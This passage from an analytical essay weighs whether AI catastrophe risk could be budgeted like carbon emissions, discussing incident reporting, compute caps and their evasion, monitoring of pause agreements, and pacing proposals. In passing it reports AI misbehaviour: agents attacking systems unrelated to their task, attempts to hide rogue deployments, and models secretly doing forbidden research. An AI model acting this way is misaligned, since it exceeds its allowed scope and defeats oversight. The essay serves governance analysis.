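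The participant who proposed permits accepted that any model would miss some dangers but thought a rough calculation was better than none. Another participant suggested that reinsurers, who insure insurance companies, already have to allow for surprises. They do, but by studying many past disasters and charging enough to stay solvent after the next one.

Bounds are still useful for ruling out particular routes to disaster. One valuable example is the finding that agents in early 2026 couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. A regulator could enter such bounds in a ledger if it added an allowance for mistakes in the arguments behind them, though someone would have to estimate that allowance too. The sum of cautious bounds can also far exceed the true risk. If five developers could each prove only that their risk was below 2 percent, the total in the ledger would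 be up to 10 percent, and a budget of 5 percent would stop some of them even if the true total were half a percent.

### Who reports the numbers

An AI developer can lower its reported risk without falsifying anything, by choosing the more optimistic of two defensible assumptions at each step. In a calculation like Carlsmith's, lowering each of the six probabilities by a fifth would reduce the final estimate by almost three-quarters. The developer also knows far more about its own models than anyone else does, whereas a steelmaker that understates its coal use has to fool its suppliers, the tax office and anyone who compares its output with its fuel.

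A budget based on incidents could also punish the wrong companies. METR found that monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A company with excellent monitors will therefore record more incidents than an equally dangerous one with poor monitors. If regulators deduct each recorded incident from a company's budget, the company with better monitors will use up its budget first, which gives all companies a reason to stop looking for incidents.

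Outsiders also learn about incidents late and only in part. Companies describe some of them in system cards, the safety documents published with new models, so an incident during internal use may stay private until the developer releases the model. METR learned of others only through private reports from the companies. It published its assessment of February and March 2026 on 19 May. A two-month delay is short for an audit and would be very short for a national emissions inventory, but METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. If a regulator had waited for the report before deducting the risk from the budget, the companies might already have replaced the models it covered.

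Better access would help, though inspectors would still depend on the companies for some of the evidence. When METR judged whether it could trust the models' written reasoning, it relied partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. iGDP described a similar dependence in China, where outside estimates of emissions rest on government statistics, though scientists there can at least test the coal.

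Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count the harm from drugs. AI regulators could start building a similar system for incidents, with common definitions, reporting deadlines, and a heavier charge for incidents that inspectors discover than for those that companies report themselves. This could make the count of incidents reliable within a few years, but estimating the chance that any one of them ends in catastrophe would still require judgement.

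## Could a limit on compute stand in for a limit on risk?

Governments limit warming indirectly, by limiting tonnes of carbon dioxide, which they can count, and relying on the TCRE to convert tonnes into degrees. An AI risk budget could work the same way if regulators found something countable that tracked danger closely enough. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models.

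### Counting chips

Compute appeals to regulators because it requires physical hardware. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to build a leading model, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and only a few companies can make the chips. The data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed plan based on these facts. The institute wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans until somebody knows how to make it safe. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and requires developers to get approval for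 any run above 10^22. The upper limit is low by present standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The team chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs up to about 10^15 operations a second in a format common in training, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half that speed, they would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule but would struggle to evade the ban.

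Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips to check whether companies were training new models or only running old ones. Better tools are still at an early stage. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that government and industry develop prototypes and build a fully verifiable data centre.

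Gaps in the count also matter more for chips than for carbon, because a small share of the world's chips could be enough to run an entire forbidden project, while missing 1 percent of emissions changes the total by only 1 percent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the price above, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly six hours if somebody gathered them in one place.

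The thresholds apply to each training run, so they don't form a budget. Regulators could instead set a global total and divide it among developers, but total compute is a worse guide to risk than total carbon emissions are to warming. A hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^24, yet the hundred small models are probably much less dangerous than the one large model.

### What a fixed limit would allow after two years

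The danger from 10^24 FLOP, unlike the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide, changes from year to year because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the ban. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

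The cost of running models has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) presents work by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, so work that cost $50,000 would cost $296 two years later. If the compute needed fell as fast as the cost, a government cap on compute for running AI that supported 1,000 copies of an agent would support 169,000 copies two years later.

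Cost is only a rough guide to compute, though. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a level of performance is new, until competition removes it, and that part of the fall in cost would require no saving in compute. Cheaper chips also contribute, although the price of compute has fallen much more slowly. The decline in cost also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a score is new to less than fivefold a year two years later.

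Other measures give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two sets of mathematics problems, MATH 500 and AIME 2024, that differ by a factor of more than seven. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved each year, but the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models process much more text.

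| Measure | Fall per year | What a fixed limit would allow after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a model of given capability | 3-fold | 9 times as much |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold | 169 times |
| Cost of solving MATH 500 problems | 24.5-fold | 600 times |
| Cost of solving AIME 2024 problems | 3.2-fold | 10 times |
| Price of AI services, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 4 times |
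| Cost of a completed task | None | The same |

These figures measure different things, and none of them measures danger. The table is little help in deciding how fast a regulator would have to tighten the limit to keep the danger constant. The TCRE is also uncertain, but requiring an 83 percent likelihood instead of 50 percent raises the value used by only about 40 percent.

The coalition could lower its thresholds every year. But if the allowance of 16 unmonitored chips also fell by two-thirds a year, it would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They therefore want governments to ban research into better training methods as well, which would in effect hold the conversion rate steady. Carbon budgets need no such ban, because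 no discovery will make a tonne of carbon dioxide warm the planet 13 times as much.

Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could watch them through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But AI can now do some of the work too. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now outperform humans at making AI training faster when both are given the same time. A company could have AI do forbidden research on chips that were supposedly serving customers. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do much of its own development, governments would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them.

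### How developers use the compute

A model can become more dangerous after training without any increase in its training compute. Its developer can connect it to the internet, let it work alone for days, or run a million copies. Developers can also get better answers from some models by letting them compute for longer before they reply. A limit on training compute covers none of these changes. A limit on the compute for running models would cover more, but checks on data centres can't find a model on somebody's desktop. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less.

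Safety knowledge lowers the risk from a given amount of compute. In Gan's models of AI development, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The same training run could then be roughly a third as dangerous.

Some compute makes AI safer because developers use it for safety research. A regulator who counted every operation equally would penalise that research. Exempting it would require inspectors to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is much harder than counting chips. Developers would also have a reason to classify as much of their work as possible as safety research.

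### More chips, less warning

A pause on training becomes harder to enforce as the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Its progress would slow as the gap closed, because it would have less left to copy.

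After a year of the pause, the leader is just as far ahead in capability, but the follower has four times as much compute and could catch up in 8.61 months. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. If inspectors took ten months to discover cheating, the leader would have time to respond at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

Catching a cheat sooner requires more monitoring. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they do so within w months is

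1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's example, each country complies as long as mw, the monitoring rate times the window, is at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of getting caught in time. Neither country will fund monitoring at a rate above 0.0556 a month, because the monitoring would then cost more than the country gains from the agreement. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and the agreement no longer holds after that.

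If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would hold for only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from holding at all. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the beginning, so the agreement could never hold at the original monitoring cost.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan used illustrative figures for the cost of monitoring and the value of winning. The general result, that the time to respond keeps shrinking as long as compute grows during the pause, depends less on those figures.

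In the model, a freeze on the number of chips would stop the clock. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan would track new chips but would let companies keep making them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that while the chips exist, a country could break the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. A pause that leaves the chips in place is like an agreement to stop burning coal while countries keep building coal-fired power stations.

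### What to hold fixed

Inspectors can check whether developers have stayed within a limit on compute, but the risk can still vary under that limit. People care about limiting the risk itself, yet nobody can directly check whether developers have stayed within a risk limit. Gan's work on risk ceilings includes a rule that sets minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers. In Gan's scenario, the rule delays the most capable model by exactly a year, however well the safety research goes. If the research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

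A compute limit is still more practical to write into a treaty than a risk limit, because a country can verify that its rival is complying without trusting the rival's opinion about the danger. But governments that enforced a compute limit perfectly might not know whether they had accepted a 1 percent risk of catastrophe or a 20 percent one.

### Weighting compute by danger

One way to narrow this gap is to count some compute more heavily. International banking rules do something similar, by requiring banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk for models that companies use internally:

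score = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R are each scored from 0 to 1. A higher overall score would trigger stricter precautions, such as more testing or limits on network access.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it also feeds into software that other systems depend on, so its reach is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25 weighted FLOP, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25.

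However, the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the weight for autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and the weight for reach anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta uses the upper end of both ranges to discourage secrecy. This doubles the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier. With the lower ends, the score would be about 1.7 × 10^25. The higher score is almost four times the lower one, and the difference comes entirely from the weights, since the company disclosed the compute exactly.

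The weights bring back the measurement problem in a milder form. Inspectors could confirm how many people use a model and whether it can release code, which is much easier than estimating the chance of extinction. But they couldn't confirm that those facts justify an autonomy score of 0.70, or that a model scoring 0.70 is twice as dangerous as one scoring 0.35.

Both weights are also relative to the industry's current extremes, so the baseline for measuring risk can move. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous as any before it, this agent's autonomy weight would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score would halve, even though the agent would be just as dangerous as before.

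Companies would have an incentive to argue for low weights, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. Mehta's remedies include standard tables for assigning the weights, outside audits, and publishing the company's own score beside the standard one. These would make the scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the system rests on "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. He proposes trial exercises to test and correct it. The exercises would measure, for example, how quickly people respond to a stolen model, so they could improve the response without showing whether a high score predicts a catastrophe.

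The score is more useful for deciding which models need extra precautions than for tracking how much of a risk budget has been used. A regulator can reasonably demand more tests for an agent that scores 6 × 10^25 than for one that scores 10^24. But to subtract either score from a risk budget, the regulator would need to know how many weighted FLOP correspond to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and nobody has a way to measure that.

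## Can a path within the total be planned and kept to?

A plan fits the carbon budget if yearly emissions reach zero before their total exceeds the budget. Because the timing of emissions hardly affects the warming, planners can decide how quickly to cut them each year for other reasons, such as cost or how soon existing steelworks and cars will wear out.

The simplest plan is a straight line from today's level down to zero, which makes the area a triangle. The world emits about 42 GtCO2 a year and had 130 GtCO2 left for 1.5 °C at the start of 2026, so the number of years T until emissions reach zero comes from

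½ × 42 × T = 130

which gives T ≈ 6.2. Emissions would have to fall by about 6.8 GtCO2 every year and reach zero in early 2032. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives a similar answer, with cuts of 6 GtCO2 a year and net zero by 2032. For comparison, fossil emissions fell by roughly 2 GtCO2 in 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and emptied airports.

Waiting makes a straight-line decline steeper and brings its end closer. If emissions stay at 42 GtCO2 for one more year, 88 GtCO2 remains. The decline can then last only 4.2 years, with cuts of 10 GtCO2 a year, and emissions must reach zero in early 2031 instead of early 2032. Cutting by a constant percentage avoids a fixed end date, but the cut would have to be about 28 percent every year. For 1.7 °C, Climate Change Tracker gives a much gentler decline of 1.6 GtCO2 a year, reaching net zero in 2050.

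### Britain's five-year budgets

Few governments have written a path like this into law. Britain did so in the Climate Change Act of 2008, which requires the government to cap total national greenhouse gas emissions over each five-year period. Ministers normally have to set each cap about twelve years before the period begins, after advice from an independent Climate Change Committee. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress. The first cap, for 2008 to 2012, was 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into carbon dioxide at a standard rate. The sixth, for 2033 to 2037, is 965 million tonnes.

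A five-year total is harder to game than a target for a single year, because high emissions in one year leave less for the other four. It also allows for a cold winter or a recession. The government can carry unused allowance forward but can borrow no more than 1 percent of the next budget.

Britain met its first three budgets, the third by about 15 percent. Some of that was luck, since the financial crisis and later the pandemic cut emissions. But Britain also closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. The caps cover emissions inside the country, but not those from making the goods Britain imports.

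The Act has some force in court. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting later budgets were unlawful, partly because ministers hadn't had enough information about whether the policies would work. But a future Parliament could repeal the Act. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, which had supported it in opposition and tightened its 2050 target in government, promised to do so.

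### What countries promised each other

The Paris Agreement requires less of countries. Each country chooses its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Countries have to submit pledges but aren't legally obliged to achieve them, and nobody adjusts the pledges to make them add up to the carbon budget.

Current pledges fall short of the necessary emissions cuts. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published "The point of return", its annual report on this gap, in October 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions need to fall 18 percent below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Delivering the current pledges in full would cut them by only 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

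Even those necessary cuts follow a path on which warming exceeds 1.5 °C and later returns to it. If countries met all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above that path, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the path in the previous year's report, which assumed that cuts had started in 2020, so the apparent progress of nine billion tonnes came from redrawing the path.

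A country can keep its climate pledge without doing much to cut emissions. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, while those on track have typically set targets weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway. An AI company that could choose its own risk limit would likewise be tempted to set one it would meet without changing course.

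Total emissions are still rising, but slowly. The Global Carbon Project projects 43.3 GtCO2 for 2026, up from 42.8 in 2025. Emissions grew by an average of 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before. Carbon Brief reports that the 2026 figure would be a record, even though fossil emissions probably fell slightly, largely because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia more than offset the fall. The straight line to zero allowed about 38.6 GtCO2 for the year, so projected emissions exceed it by almost 5 GtCO2 in its first year.

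Falling behind on emissions cuts adds a calculable amount of warming. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that every five years at current emissions adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming. The TCRE gives nearly the same result, since five years at 42 GtCO2 a year, with 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 GtCO2, comes to 0.09 °C.

### A risk that shrinks every century

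Toby Ord's budget for existential risk also comes with a path. With a risk of 1 percent this century that falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving them all is

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.905

The risks along this path add up to a finite total, although the risk never reaches zero. Each century's risk is nine-tenths of the previous century's, so the total is ten times the first century's risk. Similarly, if the world cut carbon dioxide emissions by a tenth every year from 42 GtCO2, it would emit 420 GtCO2 in total, more than three times the budget for 1.5 °C.

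Both the starting level of risk and its rate of decline matter. If the risk fell by only a hundredth each century, the chance of lasting safety would drop to 37 percent. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk for the current century at about one in six. If the risk started there and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have only a 17 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Ord therefore wants humanity to bring the risk down to a low level before following the gradual decline.

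Ord gives two reasons why a long decline is possible. Some protections, such as institutions that manage dangerous technologies, keep working for many centuries. The number of dangerous technologies left to invent may also be limited. Neither reason helps much with the next few years of AI development, when most forecasters who worry about catastrophe expect the danger to grow as the models improve. A plan for those years has to be measured in months, so Britain's twelve years of notice would be far too long.

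### Proposals to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development, which broadly means controlling when more capable systems arrive. The AI Futures Project published its proposals for the United States about a week later, and described them as tentative. It offered four options:

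| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause improvements to the most capable models | Companies use all their compute to serve customers |
| Set minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research |
| Limit which models may do AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Cap the risk | Each company stays below 1 percent existential risk a month |

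The pause is the easiest to start, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Under the minimum shares, companies would publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would have little reason to use that compute for secret capability work if it had to publish the results. The limit on research models would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

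The AI Futures Project considered the risk cap the best option in principle. Under a cap, a company would gain from choosing a safer design even if that design needed ten times as much compute, and it could move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. But outside assessors would have to make subjective estimates of the risk, which makes it easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse the cap. The cap also doesn't limit the total risk.

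Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed pacing in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

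Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models. Spending an extra year or two on safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit self-improvement and the general pace of development. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Amodei also rejected the view that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. That is a fair objection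 to any budget that assigns a fixed risk to each new model, although a budget could assign less risk to a more careful release.

The most specific proposal was that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic also took steps of its own, including delaying a training run.

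### How much time the proposals buy

A day after the second essay, Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimated how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
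|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The longer waiting period delays the second milestone by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. Anthropic delayed its training run by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. All these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

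Lifland welcomed most of Amodei's principles but thought they fell far short of what was needed. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore proposed that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

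The disagreement is largely about how quickly safety research can reduce the danger. If the research needs only one or two extra years, the United States might get most of that time by slowing down while it is still ahead, but no domestic plan can provide ten years.

The AI Futures Project has also become less keen on its own risk cap. Lifland's reply cites a recent post in which the group argues that regulators should not, for now, set the pace by assessing each model's safety case. The group prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research.

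### Why timing matters for AI

A planner can move a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions from 2027 to 2035 with little effect on eventual warming. But moving a year of AI development can change the total risk a great deal, because the risk has two parts that respond differently to delay. State hazard grows with every month that people use a model, while step hazard depends only on how far capability advances.

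Suppose that developing much stronger AI carries a total step hazard of 0.05, however long it takes, and that the models in use along the way carry a state hazard of 0.005 a month. If development takes 12 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.11, which gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it takes 24 months, the step hazard is still 0.05 but the state hazard doubles to 0.12. The total is then 0.17, so slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe to 16 percent.

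Now suppose the developer first spends a year on safety research with its current, weaker model, which has a state hazard of only 0.001 a month. The year of waiting adds 0.012 to the total. If the research halves every later hazard, those hazards add 0.055 instead of 0.11, which brings the total to 0.067. The chance of catastrophe falls to 6.5 percent. The same research could not prevent a catastrophe during development if it were done after development.

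Gan writes the hazard as

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

where speed is how fast capability advances, step hazard is the danger per unit of advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Going at half the speed halves the second term for twice as long, so it cancels out over the whole journey, but the first term lasts twice as long. Delay reduces the total only if it increases S by enough to make up for the extra state hazard.

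Gan uses this to put a value on a month's pause, provided that development afterwards follows the same path as before. If a month of research removes a fraction m of all later hazard, the hazard still to come is A, and the current model's hazard is w a month, a short pause saves roughly

m × A − w

of cumulative hazard for each month it lasts. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development lasts 18 months. At the start, a month of pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Its value falls as models become more dangerous to keep in use and less of the hazard lies ahead. After month 15.9, it adds more danger than it removes.

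A later pause can be better than one at the start, because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and early findings may not carry over to later models. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time for a year-long pause is just after the ninth month. That pause leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for one at the start.

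Rules that slow development near the end are riskier. Gan tests a much longer waiting period, in which AI research uses only models from 21 months earlier. If safety research achieves nothing, the longer wait raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because the world spends more time with the most dangerous models.

### A year of safety research first

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. The scenario uses inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Going from the first to the second at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of losing control. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The risk ceiling is 0.0492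 a month across three companies.

The hazard in this scenario rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, and three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so all of them take about 17 months. Only 30 months are available, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

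In the first year of Gan's plan, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and makes no stronger models. It then follows the original 18-month path, a year late. Since compute doubles every six months, the developer has four times as much at each stage as in the original plan, so it can keep to the old schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

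This plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The plan gives up 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The table compares this plan with other paths. In the second row, from a companion model by Gan, the extra compute for safety comes from customers, mostly early on, and development isn't delayed.

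| Path | Longest delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% (assumed) |
| More safety research, paid for by customers | None | 51% |
| Pause for a year, moving compute from capability research to safety, then resume the original path | 12 months | 15% |
| Gan's plan, with safety research 69 percent as productive as assumed | 12 months | 8% |
| Gan's plan, with safety research as productive as assumed | 12 months | 2% |

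The order of the work reduces risk much more than the ceiling does. The ceiling alone would still allow a 77 percent risk. Gan notes that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit the risk directly, but a developer would still have to build enough safety knowledge before the rival caught up.

### An unmeasured number

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project judged that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk and that a system of outside risk assessment would cut this to 40 percent. Gan inferred a figure from these judgements by treating the second case as a year's pause for safety research at the usual share of compute. To produce that reduction, each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

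If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, safety research would be less than half as productive in the same calculation. Enough halvings would then take more than 30 months even if all compute went to safety, so no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. We can use the model to work out what a set of judgements implies, but the 8 percent is only as reliable as those judgements.

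Some of Gan's results depend less on the overall level of danger. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, and the ceiling falls in proportion, the developer needs the same number of halvings and the same productivity to keep both promises. In the companion model, early safety research paid for by customers cuts that 25 percent risk to 14 percent.

Other assumptions matter more. The main plan relies on research with early models to protect against much stronger ones. If half of that protection disappears as capability rises, safety research must be more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work. The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does, that companies obey the rules, and that somebody can measure the hazard each month.

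Better evidence about safety research would make a plan more credible and reduce the services it has to give up. A government that could rule out anything below the assumed productivity could keep both promises with a safety phase of 7.5 months, giving up 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent. Amodei's argument that current models are much better to study than older ones is a reason to expect higher productivity than a few years ago, but not an estimate of it.

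## Who gets what share?

Even if governments agreed on a total and a path, they would still have to decide how much each country may emit. Researchers have proposed many rules for this, most of which combine five basic ideas.

### Dividing the carbon budget

Grandfathering gives each country a share of the remaining budget equal to its share of current emissions. As *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) points out, the rule is simple, uses data that already exist, and has advantages in negotiations. But unless it also counts past emissions, it can give the largest budgets to the countries that have already used too much.

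Equal division per person rests on the view that everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere, so a country's share depends only on its population. Contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute proposed in the early 1990s, is a compromise in which countries start from their current emissions and move to equal emissions per person by an agreed date, while the world total shrinks. Critics worried that this would reward population growth, so the institute let negotiators pick a year after which a growing population would not increase a country's allowance.

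Historical responsibility also counts countries' past emissions. Suppose two countries with equal populations have emitted 80 and 20 tonnes, and 40 tonnes remain. Past and future emissions then total 140 tonnes, or 70 for each country. The country that emitted 20 may emit another 50. The other has a share of −10, which it can meet only by removing carbon dioxide from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere.

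Under the ability-to-pay approach, richer countries make deeper emissions cuts. In *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (2019), van den Berg and colleagues use a version in which a country with twice the world's average income cuts 26 percent more than average. If the average cut is 10 percent, that country cuts 12.6 percent.

### What 130 GtCO2 comes to per person

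About 130 GtCO2 remained for 1.5 °C at the start of 2026, and the world has about 8.3 billion people:

130 billion tonnes ÷ 8.3 billion people ≈ 15.7 tonnes per person

Those 15.7 tonnes have to last forever. The table shows how long each country's share would last if its people kept emitting at their 2023 rate.

| Country | Emissions per person in 2023 | Equal shares | Grandfathering | Halfway between |
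|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.8 tonnes | 14 months | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| India | 2.1 tonnes | 7.6 years | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 tonnes | 112 years | 3.2 years | 58 years |

Grandfathering gives each American about 45 tonnes, each Indian 6.7 and each Ethiopian less than half a tonne. It looks even-handed here because every country's share lasts equally long. The last column averages the two rules, which is how van den Berg's team turned contraction and convergence into a fixed budget. Ethiopia wouldn't really take a century to use its equal share, because its emissions will grow as more people get electricity and cars.

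These figures leave out forest clearing. They also count emissions in the country that produces the goods, which is the usual basis under the United Nations climate treaties, according to *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024). Counting them in the country that uses the goods can greatly change a country's position. In 2020 Switzerland emitted about 4 tonnes per person by the first method and 12 by the second.

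### How far apart the rules are

Van den Berg's team compared the main rules for dividing a 2 °C budget of roughly 1,000 GtCO2, counted from 2011. The United States' share ranged from 160 GtCO2 under grandfathering, about 30 years of its emissions, to less than −300 GtCO2 under a rule that combines historical responsibility with ability to pay. That combined rule gave China and India together more than 80 percent of the world's budget. The team warned that freezing part of the calculation after 2030 probably overstated the contrast. A second method still put the American share at −150 GtCO2.

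The shares also depend on when the count of past emissions begins. If it began in 1990 instead of 1850, the combined rule would give the United States and the European Union each 90 to 100 GtCO2 more, and China 95 GtCO2 less. The usual argument for 1990 is that earlier emitters didn't know they were doing harm. But figures that the International Court of Justice (2025) quotes from the Intergovernmental Panel imply that a 1990 start would leave out 58 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions between industrialization and 2019.

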